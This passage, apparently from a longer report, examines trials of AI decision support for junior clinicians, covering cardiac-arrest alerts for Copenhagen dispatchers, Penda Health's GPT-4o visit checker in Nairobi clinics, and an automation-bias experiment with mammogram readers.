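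The trial did not select dispatchers for inexperience. About 70% were nurses and the rest were paramedics, all with six weeks' training in handling emergency calls. The case is relevant to junior decision-makers because the advice arrived during a decision made in seconds. Dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest about 100 seconds into the call on average, and a handover from the police took up the first 15 seconds.

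### The trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a neural network that predates today's large language models. One part transcribed the call, and another used the words so far to estimate the likelihood of cardiac arrest, updating every second. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that the network gave dispatchers no reasons for its predictions.

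When the estimate crossed a set threshold, the software assigned the call at random to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore it or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board. In the other group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not show it.

Over 16 months the software randomised 5,242 calls, of which 4,283 turned out to be false alarms. The researchers excluded another 305 for reasons such as repeat calls about the same patient or CPR already under way. This left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 without. The alert could hardly affect whether the patient had really had an arrest, so excluding this many calls after randomisation is less of a worry than it would normally be.

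Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with alerts (296 of 318) and 90.5% of those without (304 of 336), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). They were no faster with alerts, taking 1.72 minutes compared with 1.70 without. They gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% of those without, also not a significant difference.

Yet the model on its own detected 85.0% of all arrests (its sensitivity), against 77.5% for dispatchers. Blomberg and colleagues describe the 77.5% as the performance of dispatchers alone, although the system showed dispatchers an alert on about half of the calls it flagged.

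The dispatchers' 77.5% is lower than the 90.5% in the control group because the two figures cover different calls. The 77.5% covers all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the 169,049 calls that the model analysed, while the 90.5% covers only arrests that the model had flagged, which tend to be easier to recognise. If a caller says her husband has collapsed and isn't breathing, the model and the dispatcher will probably both recognise an arrest, but both may miss it if she says he is having a fit.

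The model and the dispatchers seem to have recognised mostly the same cardiac arrests. The model flagged 85 of every 100 arrests. If dispatchers recognised about 90% of those 85, or about 77, that was nearly all the arrests they recognised, so they can have caught very few of the 15 that the model missed. This estimate is rough because the trial's exclusions removed some of the flagged arrests.

### Why most of the alerts were false

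The model was wrong about only a small share of ordinary calls. Its specificity, the share of calls without an arrest that it correctly left alone, was 97.4%. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct. Let *s* be the sensitivity, *t* the specificity and *r* the share of calls that concern an arrest. Then

**share of alerts that are correct = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *r*))**

The trial's figures for the other three quantities give an *r* of 0.0066, or about 66 arrests in 10,000 calls, which matches the 1,110 arrests in 169,049 calls. The same arithmetic works for the dispatchers, whose specificity was 99.6%.

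| In 10,000 calls | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised, out of 66 | 56 | 51 |
| Arrests missed | 10 | 15 |
| False alarms, out of 9,934 other calls | 258 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 18% | 56% |

The model finds five more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers but raises 218 more false alarms. Most of its alerts are false because there are about 150 other calls for every arrest, so wrongly flagging even 2.6% of those calls produces far more false alerts than correct ones. If arrests were ten times as common, about 70% of the same model's alerts would be correct. At the real rate, the model would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.6% of other calls for half its alerts to be correct.

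Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance when events are this rare. A dispatcher who never suspected a cardiac arrest would be right in 99.3% of calls, while the alert model was right in 97.3%. Because the simple model of the gain from advice counts every error equally, it would score that dispatcher above the alert model, even though the dispatcher would miss every arrest.

Missing an arrest and raising a false alarm have very different consequences. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and made 1,519 more emergency ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%. The number of extra dispatches is smaller than the number of false alarms because about two-thirds of the patients with false alarms got the full emergency response anyway. There would have been roughly 28 extra dispatches for each additional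 arrest recognised, which a service with spare ambulances might well accept.

For a dispatcher, though, the same figures are a reason to doubt the alerts. About five alerts a day appeared on screen across the whole centre, and only about one concerned a real arrest. When dispatchers were not already treating a call as an arrest, fewer than one alert in 25 was correct. A dispatcher who learned from experience that unexpected alerts were almost always wrong would have well-calibrated trust, but could still miss patients whom the alerts might have saved.

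A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more arrests. Alerts in the Nairobi clinics involve the same trade-off. A higher threshold would also tend to delay correct alerts, because the model would need to process more of the conversation before its estimate crossed the threshold.

### Why recognition barely improved

The alerts changed little partly because the dispatchers already performed well. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, based on an earlier comparison between the model and dispatchers. But dispatchers in the control group recognised 90.5% of the arrests without alerts, so even perfect performance would have added only 9.5 points.

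Dispatchers still had some room to improve. They missed 22 of the 318 arrests in the alert group even though the alert was on the screen. If they had followed every alert, they would have recognised all 318, and a trial of this size would easily have detected that gain.

Late alerts explain little of this. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with about 22 seconds after the hidden alert in the control group. These averages may hide some alerts that came after the dispatcher had already recognised the arrest. But that can't have happened in the 22 calls where the dispatcher never recognised it, and calls lasted nearly seven minutes on average, so most of those dispatchers probably had time to act.

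The data show that dispatchers often failed to act on correct alerts, but not why. They may not have noticed the alerts, or may not have believed them. Hou and colleagues cite research suggesting that stress can lead people to reject correct solutions. Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

The experiment may also have weakened dispatchers' trust in the tool. The software hid half of the alerts, and the model never analysed a quarter of the calls because the servers were too small. The model also missed some cardiac arrests, so dispatchers would have seen an alert for only about a third of all arrests. In routine use, a working system would show alerts for a much larger share.

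The trial also had too few cases to rule out a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.6-point difference is roughly −1.6 to +6.8. If the difference is real, alerts helped dispatchers recognise about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, close to the rate at which the trauma doctors accepted correct advice after a wrong answer. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take around 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group. Because the trial randomised calls rather than dispatchers, dispatchers could have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them, which would make the measured benefit too small.

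### Trials and deployments since

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment for cardiac arrest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies published from 2021 to August 2026 and found 18. Only two were randomised trials, and they found no consistent improvement across the two trials.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrasting Swedish trial, in which dispatchers chose where to send an ambulance that had become free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, and in a random half of cases the screen then marked the one with the highest predicted risk. The model behind the predictions was trained on past calls, and the researchers last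 updated it in June 2024. A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved the most worrying.

Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the advice and 62.5% without it, while choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The difference was barely statistically significant (P = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that rerunning their method for filling in missing data could put it on either side of the threshold. But the advice clearly changed what dispatchers did. Their choice matched the recommendation 80.9% of the time when they could see it and 54.0% when it was hidden. So the advice seems to have changed the decision in more than half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

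Several differences from Copenhagen could account for this. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the comparison when they had to choose somebody, and the advice was not a warning about a rare event that would usually be false. They also appear to have wanted the advice, since the records suggest that some repeated the request when the computer assigned them to the group without it.

They were no better at judging when to trust it, however. The screen used red for more certain predictions and orange for less certain ones. The marked patient was the right choice in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, but dispatchers followed the advice about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Following it every time would have raised their accuracy to 72.2%. Spangler and colleagues expect a larger benefit where call-takers have less formal training than these nurses, but they did not test this.

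Researchers are also developing alerts for other emergencies, where false alarms could be an even bigger problem. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (2026), Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues tested a model on recorded calls from Bergen, Norway. It detected 81.0% of strokes, including 9 of 14 that operators had missed, but wrongly flagged 20.4% of the other calls. Strokes made up 23% of the test calls, so slightly more than half of the model's alerts were correct. Strokes probably account for only about 1 in 100 of Bergen's ordinary calls. At that rate, 10,000 calls would produce 81 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones. The researchers had not yet adjusted the model's alert threshold for live use.

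Call centres are nonetheless adopting AI. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating it, although the 740 professionals surveyed wanted it to start with routine tasks such as transcription. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that Seattle's fire department had used live prompts since December 2023. The software, made by Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen model, suggests which callers dispatchers should transfer to a nurse line, so it already influences which patients get an ambulance quickly. A false prompt can delay an ambulance that a patient needs, whereas the risk from a false alert in Copenhagen was that it could send an unnecessary one.

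The department credits the prompts with a 32% rise in transfers, but there was no control group. It had also hoped dispatchers would become more consistent with one another, but they did not. It has no figures on whether callers are better off. EMS1's *Tech officer* (November 2026) reported that experts wanted the system suspended until the city completes a public evaluation, after it emerged that a 2019 memo had warned of bias related to accents, disabilities and race.

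Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, said in 2025 that the system had proved it could work and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. Beekman also reported that neighbouring Snohomish County already uses an AI assistant on emergency calls.

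## Clinical officers in Nairobi: a language model that checks each visit

The Copenhagen alerts were for cardiac arrest, which is rare, and most were false. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check ordinary outpatient visits for mistakes of every kind, which are far more common. The model's most urgent alerts have mostly been sound. Doctors who read the clinicians' notes found fewer mistakes when clinicians had the tool, but a randomised trial did not establish that it improved patients' outcomes.

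The clinicians are clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that a clinical officer completes three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship, then treats patients of every age with almost any complaint. Often there is no senior colleague to ask. Some clinical officers have many years' experience, but they see such a range of patients that nearly all of them must sometimes be junior decision-makers, facing cases they know little about.

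In July 2026, NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent the child home. The alert drew her attention to a cue and left her to find out what it meant, which is the kind of help that Klein's account of novices suggests they need. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. She finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

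### From a button to an automatic check

In 2019 and 2020, Penda had already added fixed decision trees to its electronic records to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Adherence to those guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other efforts to improve quality. But the reminders covered few conditions and did little to help with history-taking or diagnosis.

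In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. By July it was using GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. In this first version, the clinician pressed a button during the visit and chose one of four kinds of feedback, from a short summary to a long review of the case. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians liked the tool and preferred the short summary. But some interviewees used it only for cases that seemed complex or ambiguous, and many skipped it when they felt confident.

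Advice that people have to request has a basic weakness, because clinicians may not ask for help when they have missed a problem. Njeri thought the baby had a cold, so she would have had little reason to press a button. Kahneman and Klein agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so a clinician who feels sure may still need help.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians assess 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had requested the long review. In 62% of these visits, the clinician made no change in response. The physicians judged 7.8% of the model's responses potentially harmful. Some errors came from unfamiliar local usage, such as reading "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition". The model also flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although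 that is expected at Nairobi's altitude.

The review's most worrying finding was that clinicians fully or partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations (67 of 115) but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Taken at face value, these figures would make *q* much higher than *p* in the earlier model, and clinicians worse than indiscriminate. But they reflect inertia as much as misplaced trust. The 22% appears to be the share of risky initial notes that clinicians made safer after reading the advice (118 of 547). When the researchers re-examined the 37 responses rated most serious, most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "adopt" that sort of advice by carrying on as before, while good advice requires a change of plan.

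### How the automatic version works

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that checks each visit without being asked. It works in steps:

1. The clinical officer types into one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the officer finishes and moves to another field, the software sends everything recorded so far to GPT-4o, without details that identify the patient. It adds instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of good and bad entries.
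3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a box that the officer must read and acknowledge before continuing.
5. The officer decides what to do. If the officer changes the entry, the model checks it again.

Much of the design work went into the timing. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. When the check ran earlier, the notes were often incomplete. Penda also chose a model that answered quickly over a slower, more careful one. During the first weeks, heavy use slowed the system so much that advice arrived too late, and engineers reworked it until the average response took under three seconds.

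An early fault could turn good alerts into a nuisance. If a red box appeared while an officer was typing in the next field, closing the box counted as leaving that field. This set off another check on half-finished notes, which could produce another red box. Penda's testers found the loop before the launch. They also added the green tick because officers without one were pausing in case an alert was coming.

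#### Setting the threshold in words

Penda's alert threshold is a set of written instructions and examples rather than a number like Copenhagen's, so staff adjusted it by rewriting the text. They told the model to give a red alert if vital signs such as temperature and pulse were missing, because a clinician can't sensibly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts, which made them far too frequent. The requests for more history weren't unreasonable, but meeting them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also stopped the model from recommending tests the clinics didn't have.

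The aim was to avoid alert fatigue, in which people see so many alerts that they start to ignore them. False alarms are the usual cause, but at Penda the number of justified alerts could be a problem too. Korom and colleagues' results imply that, without the tool, physicians would find a treatment error in about 57% of visits and a diagnostic error in about 35%. Because these errors are much more common than cardiac arrests, a model can raise many alerts about them and still be right most of the time. But early in the rollout, at least one part of the record was marked red on the first check in about 45% of visits, which is a lot of interruptions for somebody seeing five patients an hour.

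Some officers also complained that the tool kept changing its treatment advice. Another officer said it gave red alerts for injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the automatic version of the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the study started, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without it. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

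The first month was an induction period, and the main results come from the seven weeks after it. OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits from the whole period. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about a tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

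Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement scored only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This makes any single rating unreliable, but it can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because the physicians didn't know which group each visit came from. Random disagreement would normally make a real difference look smaller.

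A more serious limitation is that the raters saw only notes, not patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote more, about 600 characters per visit by the end compared with 490. A clinician who asked how long a cough had lasted but didn't record the answer could look worse than one who asked and recorded it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where better care is hardest to distinguish from better record-keeping. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

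The gains took time and management. In the induction month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians with the tool were leaving almost as many red alerts unresolved as the control group, whose alerts were generated but not shown. Penda then sent coaches, chose a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% in the control group. Engineers were also making the alerts faster and easier to see during this period, so coaching can't explain the whole drop.

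The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). Most of the extra time went on visits in which the model ran many checks. At the pace Njeri describes, an extra three minutes per patient would mean longer queues or fewer patients.

### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a trial began in all 16 of Penda's clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the automatic version and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

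This time the study mainly measured what happened to patients. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in followed up by phone 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Pairs of experienced Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, decided which events counted.

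Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favours the tool, whereas the raw failure rate was slightly lower without it, but neither result shows a clear difference.

#### How the adjusted estimate can favour the tool

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. The raw odds ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) / (94 ÷ 4,560), or 1.08, slightly in favour of the control group. But this ratio does not account for differences between clinics or between officers.

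The trial randomised officers, not patients, and the groups ended up very uneven within clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often in some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse whatever the tool does. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

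| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but slightly worse overall, because more of its patients attended the clinic where failure is common. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each clinic and each officer their own underlying failure rate, then estimates the tool's effect after accounting for those rates. Allowing for officers also matters because, with only about 100 failures in each group, one officer with an unusually bad record and many patients could noticeably change the total.

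Something like this probably happened in the trial, and the adjusted estimate is the better guide. The researchers report that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. NPR's report of a "23% decrease in treatment failures" describes the adjusted odds, while the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

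Six deaths and 27 hospital admissions occurred across the whole trial, and reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms.

#### Better diagnoses and plans, on paper

The panel of six family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool (1.28 to 2.36), and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). The notes were more complete with the tool. These ratings support the 2025 findings, and this time all the raters were doctors practising in Kenya.

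But the same difficulty remains, and the tool's design makes it worse. Officers could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so a treatment plan might read better because the model had written some of it, even if the patient received the same care.

The trial's results for specific diagnoses and treatments were less favourable. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition, or to avoid giving malaria drugs to patients who didn't need them. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest improvements. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, apparently because officers chose cheaper drugs or gave slightly fewer of them. That saving is more than the 4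 cents the model cost to run.

### What officers did with a thousand red alerts

The panel also audited 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in another 42.4%, or about 92% in all. It rated 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and was neutral about the rest. In Copenhagen, only 18% of alerts were correct, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. For example, advice to record a missing temperature can be appropriate even when the patient is in no danger.

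Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. So they usually did not fully follow sound alerts, even though they had to acknowledge each one. But they acted at least partly on about three-quarters of them, a much stronger response than the dispatchers had.

The panel then judged whether the officer's decision to follow the advice fully, partly or not at all was clinically justified. It found the decision justified in only 28.4% of cases and unjustified in 71.6%. The second figure does not mean that officers wrongly rejected the advice in 72% of cases, or that they mistreated 72% of these patients. Officers rejected the advice altogether in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved following some of it. At least 289 of the unjustified decisions were to follow the advice partly, even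 if every decision to follow it fully or reject it outright was unjustified.

Since the panel approved of most of the advice, it probably objected mainly to what officers had left out. For example, if an alert said to stop an antibiotic and recheck a child's oxygen level, an officer who only stopped the antibiotic would have improved the child's care but still made an unjustified decision. Some officers may also have had good reasons that they did not write down, such as a patient refusing a test or the pharmacy running out of a drug. The 71.6% is therefore best read as a measure, probably an overestimate, of how much sound advice officers left unused.

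Some of the unused advice could have helped patients who died. During the 2025 study, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not display reliably at that stage. In the control group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after the model had recommended closer examination of the heart and lungs in alerts hidden from the clinician.

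An audit of red alerts can't reveal the mistakes that the model missed. The 2025 study gives some idea, because its physicians rated visits without knowing the model's final colour:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours clearly carry information, but the physicians still judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick contained an error. For tests, the error rate was about 30% of visits whether the colour was red, yellow or green. Officers who took a green tick as confirmation would often miss an error, which is the kind of omission that automation bias can cause. The tick was meant to show only that the model had found nothing to raise, but Njeri values the tool partly because it shows her when she's "on the right track".

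### Why better decisions did not show in outcomes

Even if the tool improved diagnosis and treatment, the trial may not have found healthier patients partly because most people who visit these clinics get better anyway. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection. In the University of Birmingham's June 2026 statement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston said that many common conditions clear up by themselves, so better reasoning may barely change the result. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, for whom a mistake would have been most dangerous.

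The 2025 results suggest that any effect on treatment failure would be small. Physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of visits, but treatment failed for only about one patient in 50. If every failure came from a treatment error and all such errors were equally dangerous, cutting the errors by 13% would reduce failures from 2.0% to about 1.75%, or by 2 or 3 patients in every 1,000. The trial's adjusted estimate was five fewer per 1,000, which is more than this calculation allows. The tool may be better at catching dangerous errors than trivial ones, as red alerts are meant to be, or the estimate may be partly due to chance.

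The trial was too small to detect either effect reliably, because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. On the same assumptions, a trial would need at least 40,000 patients to detect the 23% fall in the odds. The researchers calculated that it would take over 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rarer outcomes, such as death or hospital admission, and they decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and chief AI officer at PATH, the health charity that sponsored the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

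Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home, his cold might well have cleared up within two weeks, and the trial would have recorded no treatment failure. A missed case of high blood pressure might not show up either, because the damage takes years. But longer follow-up would reveal these benefits only if officers with the tool were finding more of these conditions, and they weren't. They made a new diagnosis of high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% in the control group.

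Clinicians followed only some of the advice, which must also have reduced the benefit. The trial deliberately added no incentives to follow it, whereas Penda had coached and ranked its clinicians in the earlier study. The trial is therefore a fair test of installing the software in an ordinary clinic, but perhaps not of how much the software could help if managers worked hard to get clinicians to follow its advice.

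Officers in the control group also probably made fewer mistakes for the tool to prevent than those in most Kenyan clinics, because Penda audits its clinicians, reviews their work and gives them feedback through the electronic record. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that less well-resourced clinics might benefit more, though they may also lack the records, internet connection and tests that the tool depends on. Officers in both groups worked side by side and could learn from one another. In the earlier study, one clinician had noticed better notes even among colleagues without the tool. Many control officers had presumably used the button version in 2024, and some may have had the automatic version until a few days before the trial.

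Patients' reports can also be a poor measure of the care they receive. Korom and colleagues found that patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because many had come for medicine and were satisfied to get it. If an officer rightly refuses an antibiotic for a cold, the patient may therefore come back sooner, and a return visit with unresolved symptoms was one of the trial's definitions of failure.

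These explanations are all plausible, but they don't show that there was a benefit. The tool may have improved patients' health by too little for a trial of this size to detect, or it may have mainly improved the notes. Failures were rare, which is the strongest reason not to treat the result as evidence that the tool is useless. The best reason to doubt that care changed as much as the ratings suggest is that prescribing and diagnosis rates didn't change.

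A newer model would probably not close the gap by itself. About 92% of the red alerts were already appropriate, so a better model could improve them only slightly, and officers wouldn't act on more of them unless they came to trust the model more. It could help more by catching errors that GPT-4o marked with a green tick.

### Learning medicine or learning to avoid red

During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. In the control group, where the hidden checks continued, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. If so, *h*, the clinician's own accuracy, would be rising with use, which is the opposite of never-skilling.

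The comparison with the control group shows that changes to the model's instructions did not by themselves cause the fall in red alerts. Penda was still adjusting those instructions in the first month, but if that had caused the fall, the hidden checks in the control group would have shown a similar one. Clinicians also weren't just choosing better treatments because earlier alerts in the same visit had led them to correct their notes. First-pass alerts about the history fell too, and those came before most other advice.

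The model's alerts were used both to train the clinicians and to measure their improvement, which makes that improvement hard to interpret. A clinician who gets red alerts for missing vital signs may start to take every patient's temperature, which is better medicine. Or she may start to write down temperatures she was already taking, which helps the next clinician but doesn't change her own diagnosis. Either habit would turn the first check green. So would a plausible made-up number, though neither study reports anyone entering one.

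Clinicians also had a reason to clear red alerts whether or not the advice was good, because Penda ranked them on how often they left these alerts unresolved. The best tenth reduced their rate from 20% to zero. If about 4% of red alerts give poor advice, as in the later audit, a clinician who clears every one must sometimes be following bad advice or rewording the notes until the alert goes away.

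Some evidence suggests that clinicians were partly learning to avoid the model's alerts. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the visits. Grades from one of them, GPT-4.1, showed a 22% fall in treatment errors and a 47% fall in history-taking errors, compared with 13% and 32% in the physicians' grades. The researchers mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve it. Clinicians who spend weeks adjusting their notes to suit one language model are likely to produce notes that a related model rates highly. Yet the physicians also found an improvement, and it grew over the same weeks as first-pass alerts fell. Clinicians most likely learned some medicine, some record-keeping and something about what triggers an alert, but nobody has measured how much of each.

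Some clinicians described AI Consult as a learning tool, and one said it had made them more thoughtful about prescribing unnecessary medicines. But Agweyu and colleagues, citing a study of colonoscopy, say that long reliance on such tools could erode skill. Obong’o and colleagues did not study dependence, and they note that little is known about what happens when a tool like this is taken away.

Penda could test fairly cheaply whether officers retain what they learned. It could switch some experienced users to shadow mode for a few weeks and have physicians observe or rate their unaided visits, instead of relying on the model's own colours. The randomised trial may already have created such a group by accident. If it assigned officers afresh, as its design suggests, some lost the automatic version after 11 weeks of use. Comparing them with control officers who had never had it would give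 a first indication.

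## Inexperienced readers of mammograms: what happens when the advice is wrong

Penda's clinical officers seldom received bad advice, so the Nairobi studies show little about whether they would have noticed it. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. The best-known such experiment used mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and its least experienced participants gave the wrong answer four times in five when the advice was wrong. Later experiments confirm that wrong advice misleads clinicians, but their results differ on how much inexperience matters.

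### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as the output of an AI system. No such system existed, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The experiment therefore measures how radiologists treated advice labelled as AI a few years ago, and the results don't show how good any real model was or is.

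For each mammogram, the radiologist chose a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Low categories mean a finding is benign, and high ones mean it may be cancer. The category largely determines what happens to the patient next, though it is not a diagnosis. The suggested category was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the screen also showed a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the kind that marks the parts of an image that influenced an AI's answer.

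| Readers | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested the tool only on such cases might conclude that experience no longer mattered. Experience did make a difference when the suggestions were wrong, although readers with 13 months' experience did only slightly better than those with five. The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, an error that could send a healthy woman for a biopsy. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced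 and 1.2 for the very experienced.

Low confidence may explain part of this. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced readers typically rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own ability at 2 out of 10. They were right that the system was better than they were, but they overestimated it, since it was wrong on almost a quarter of the 50 mammograms.

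### How accurate the readers were overall

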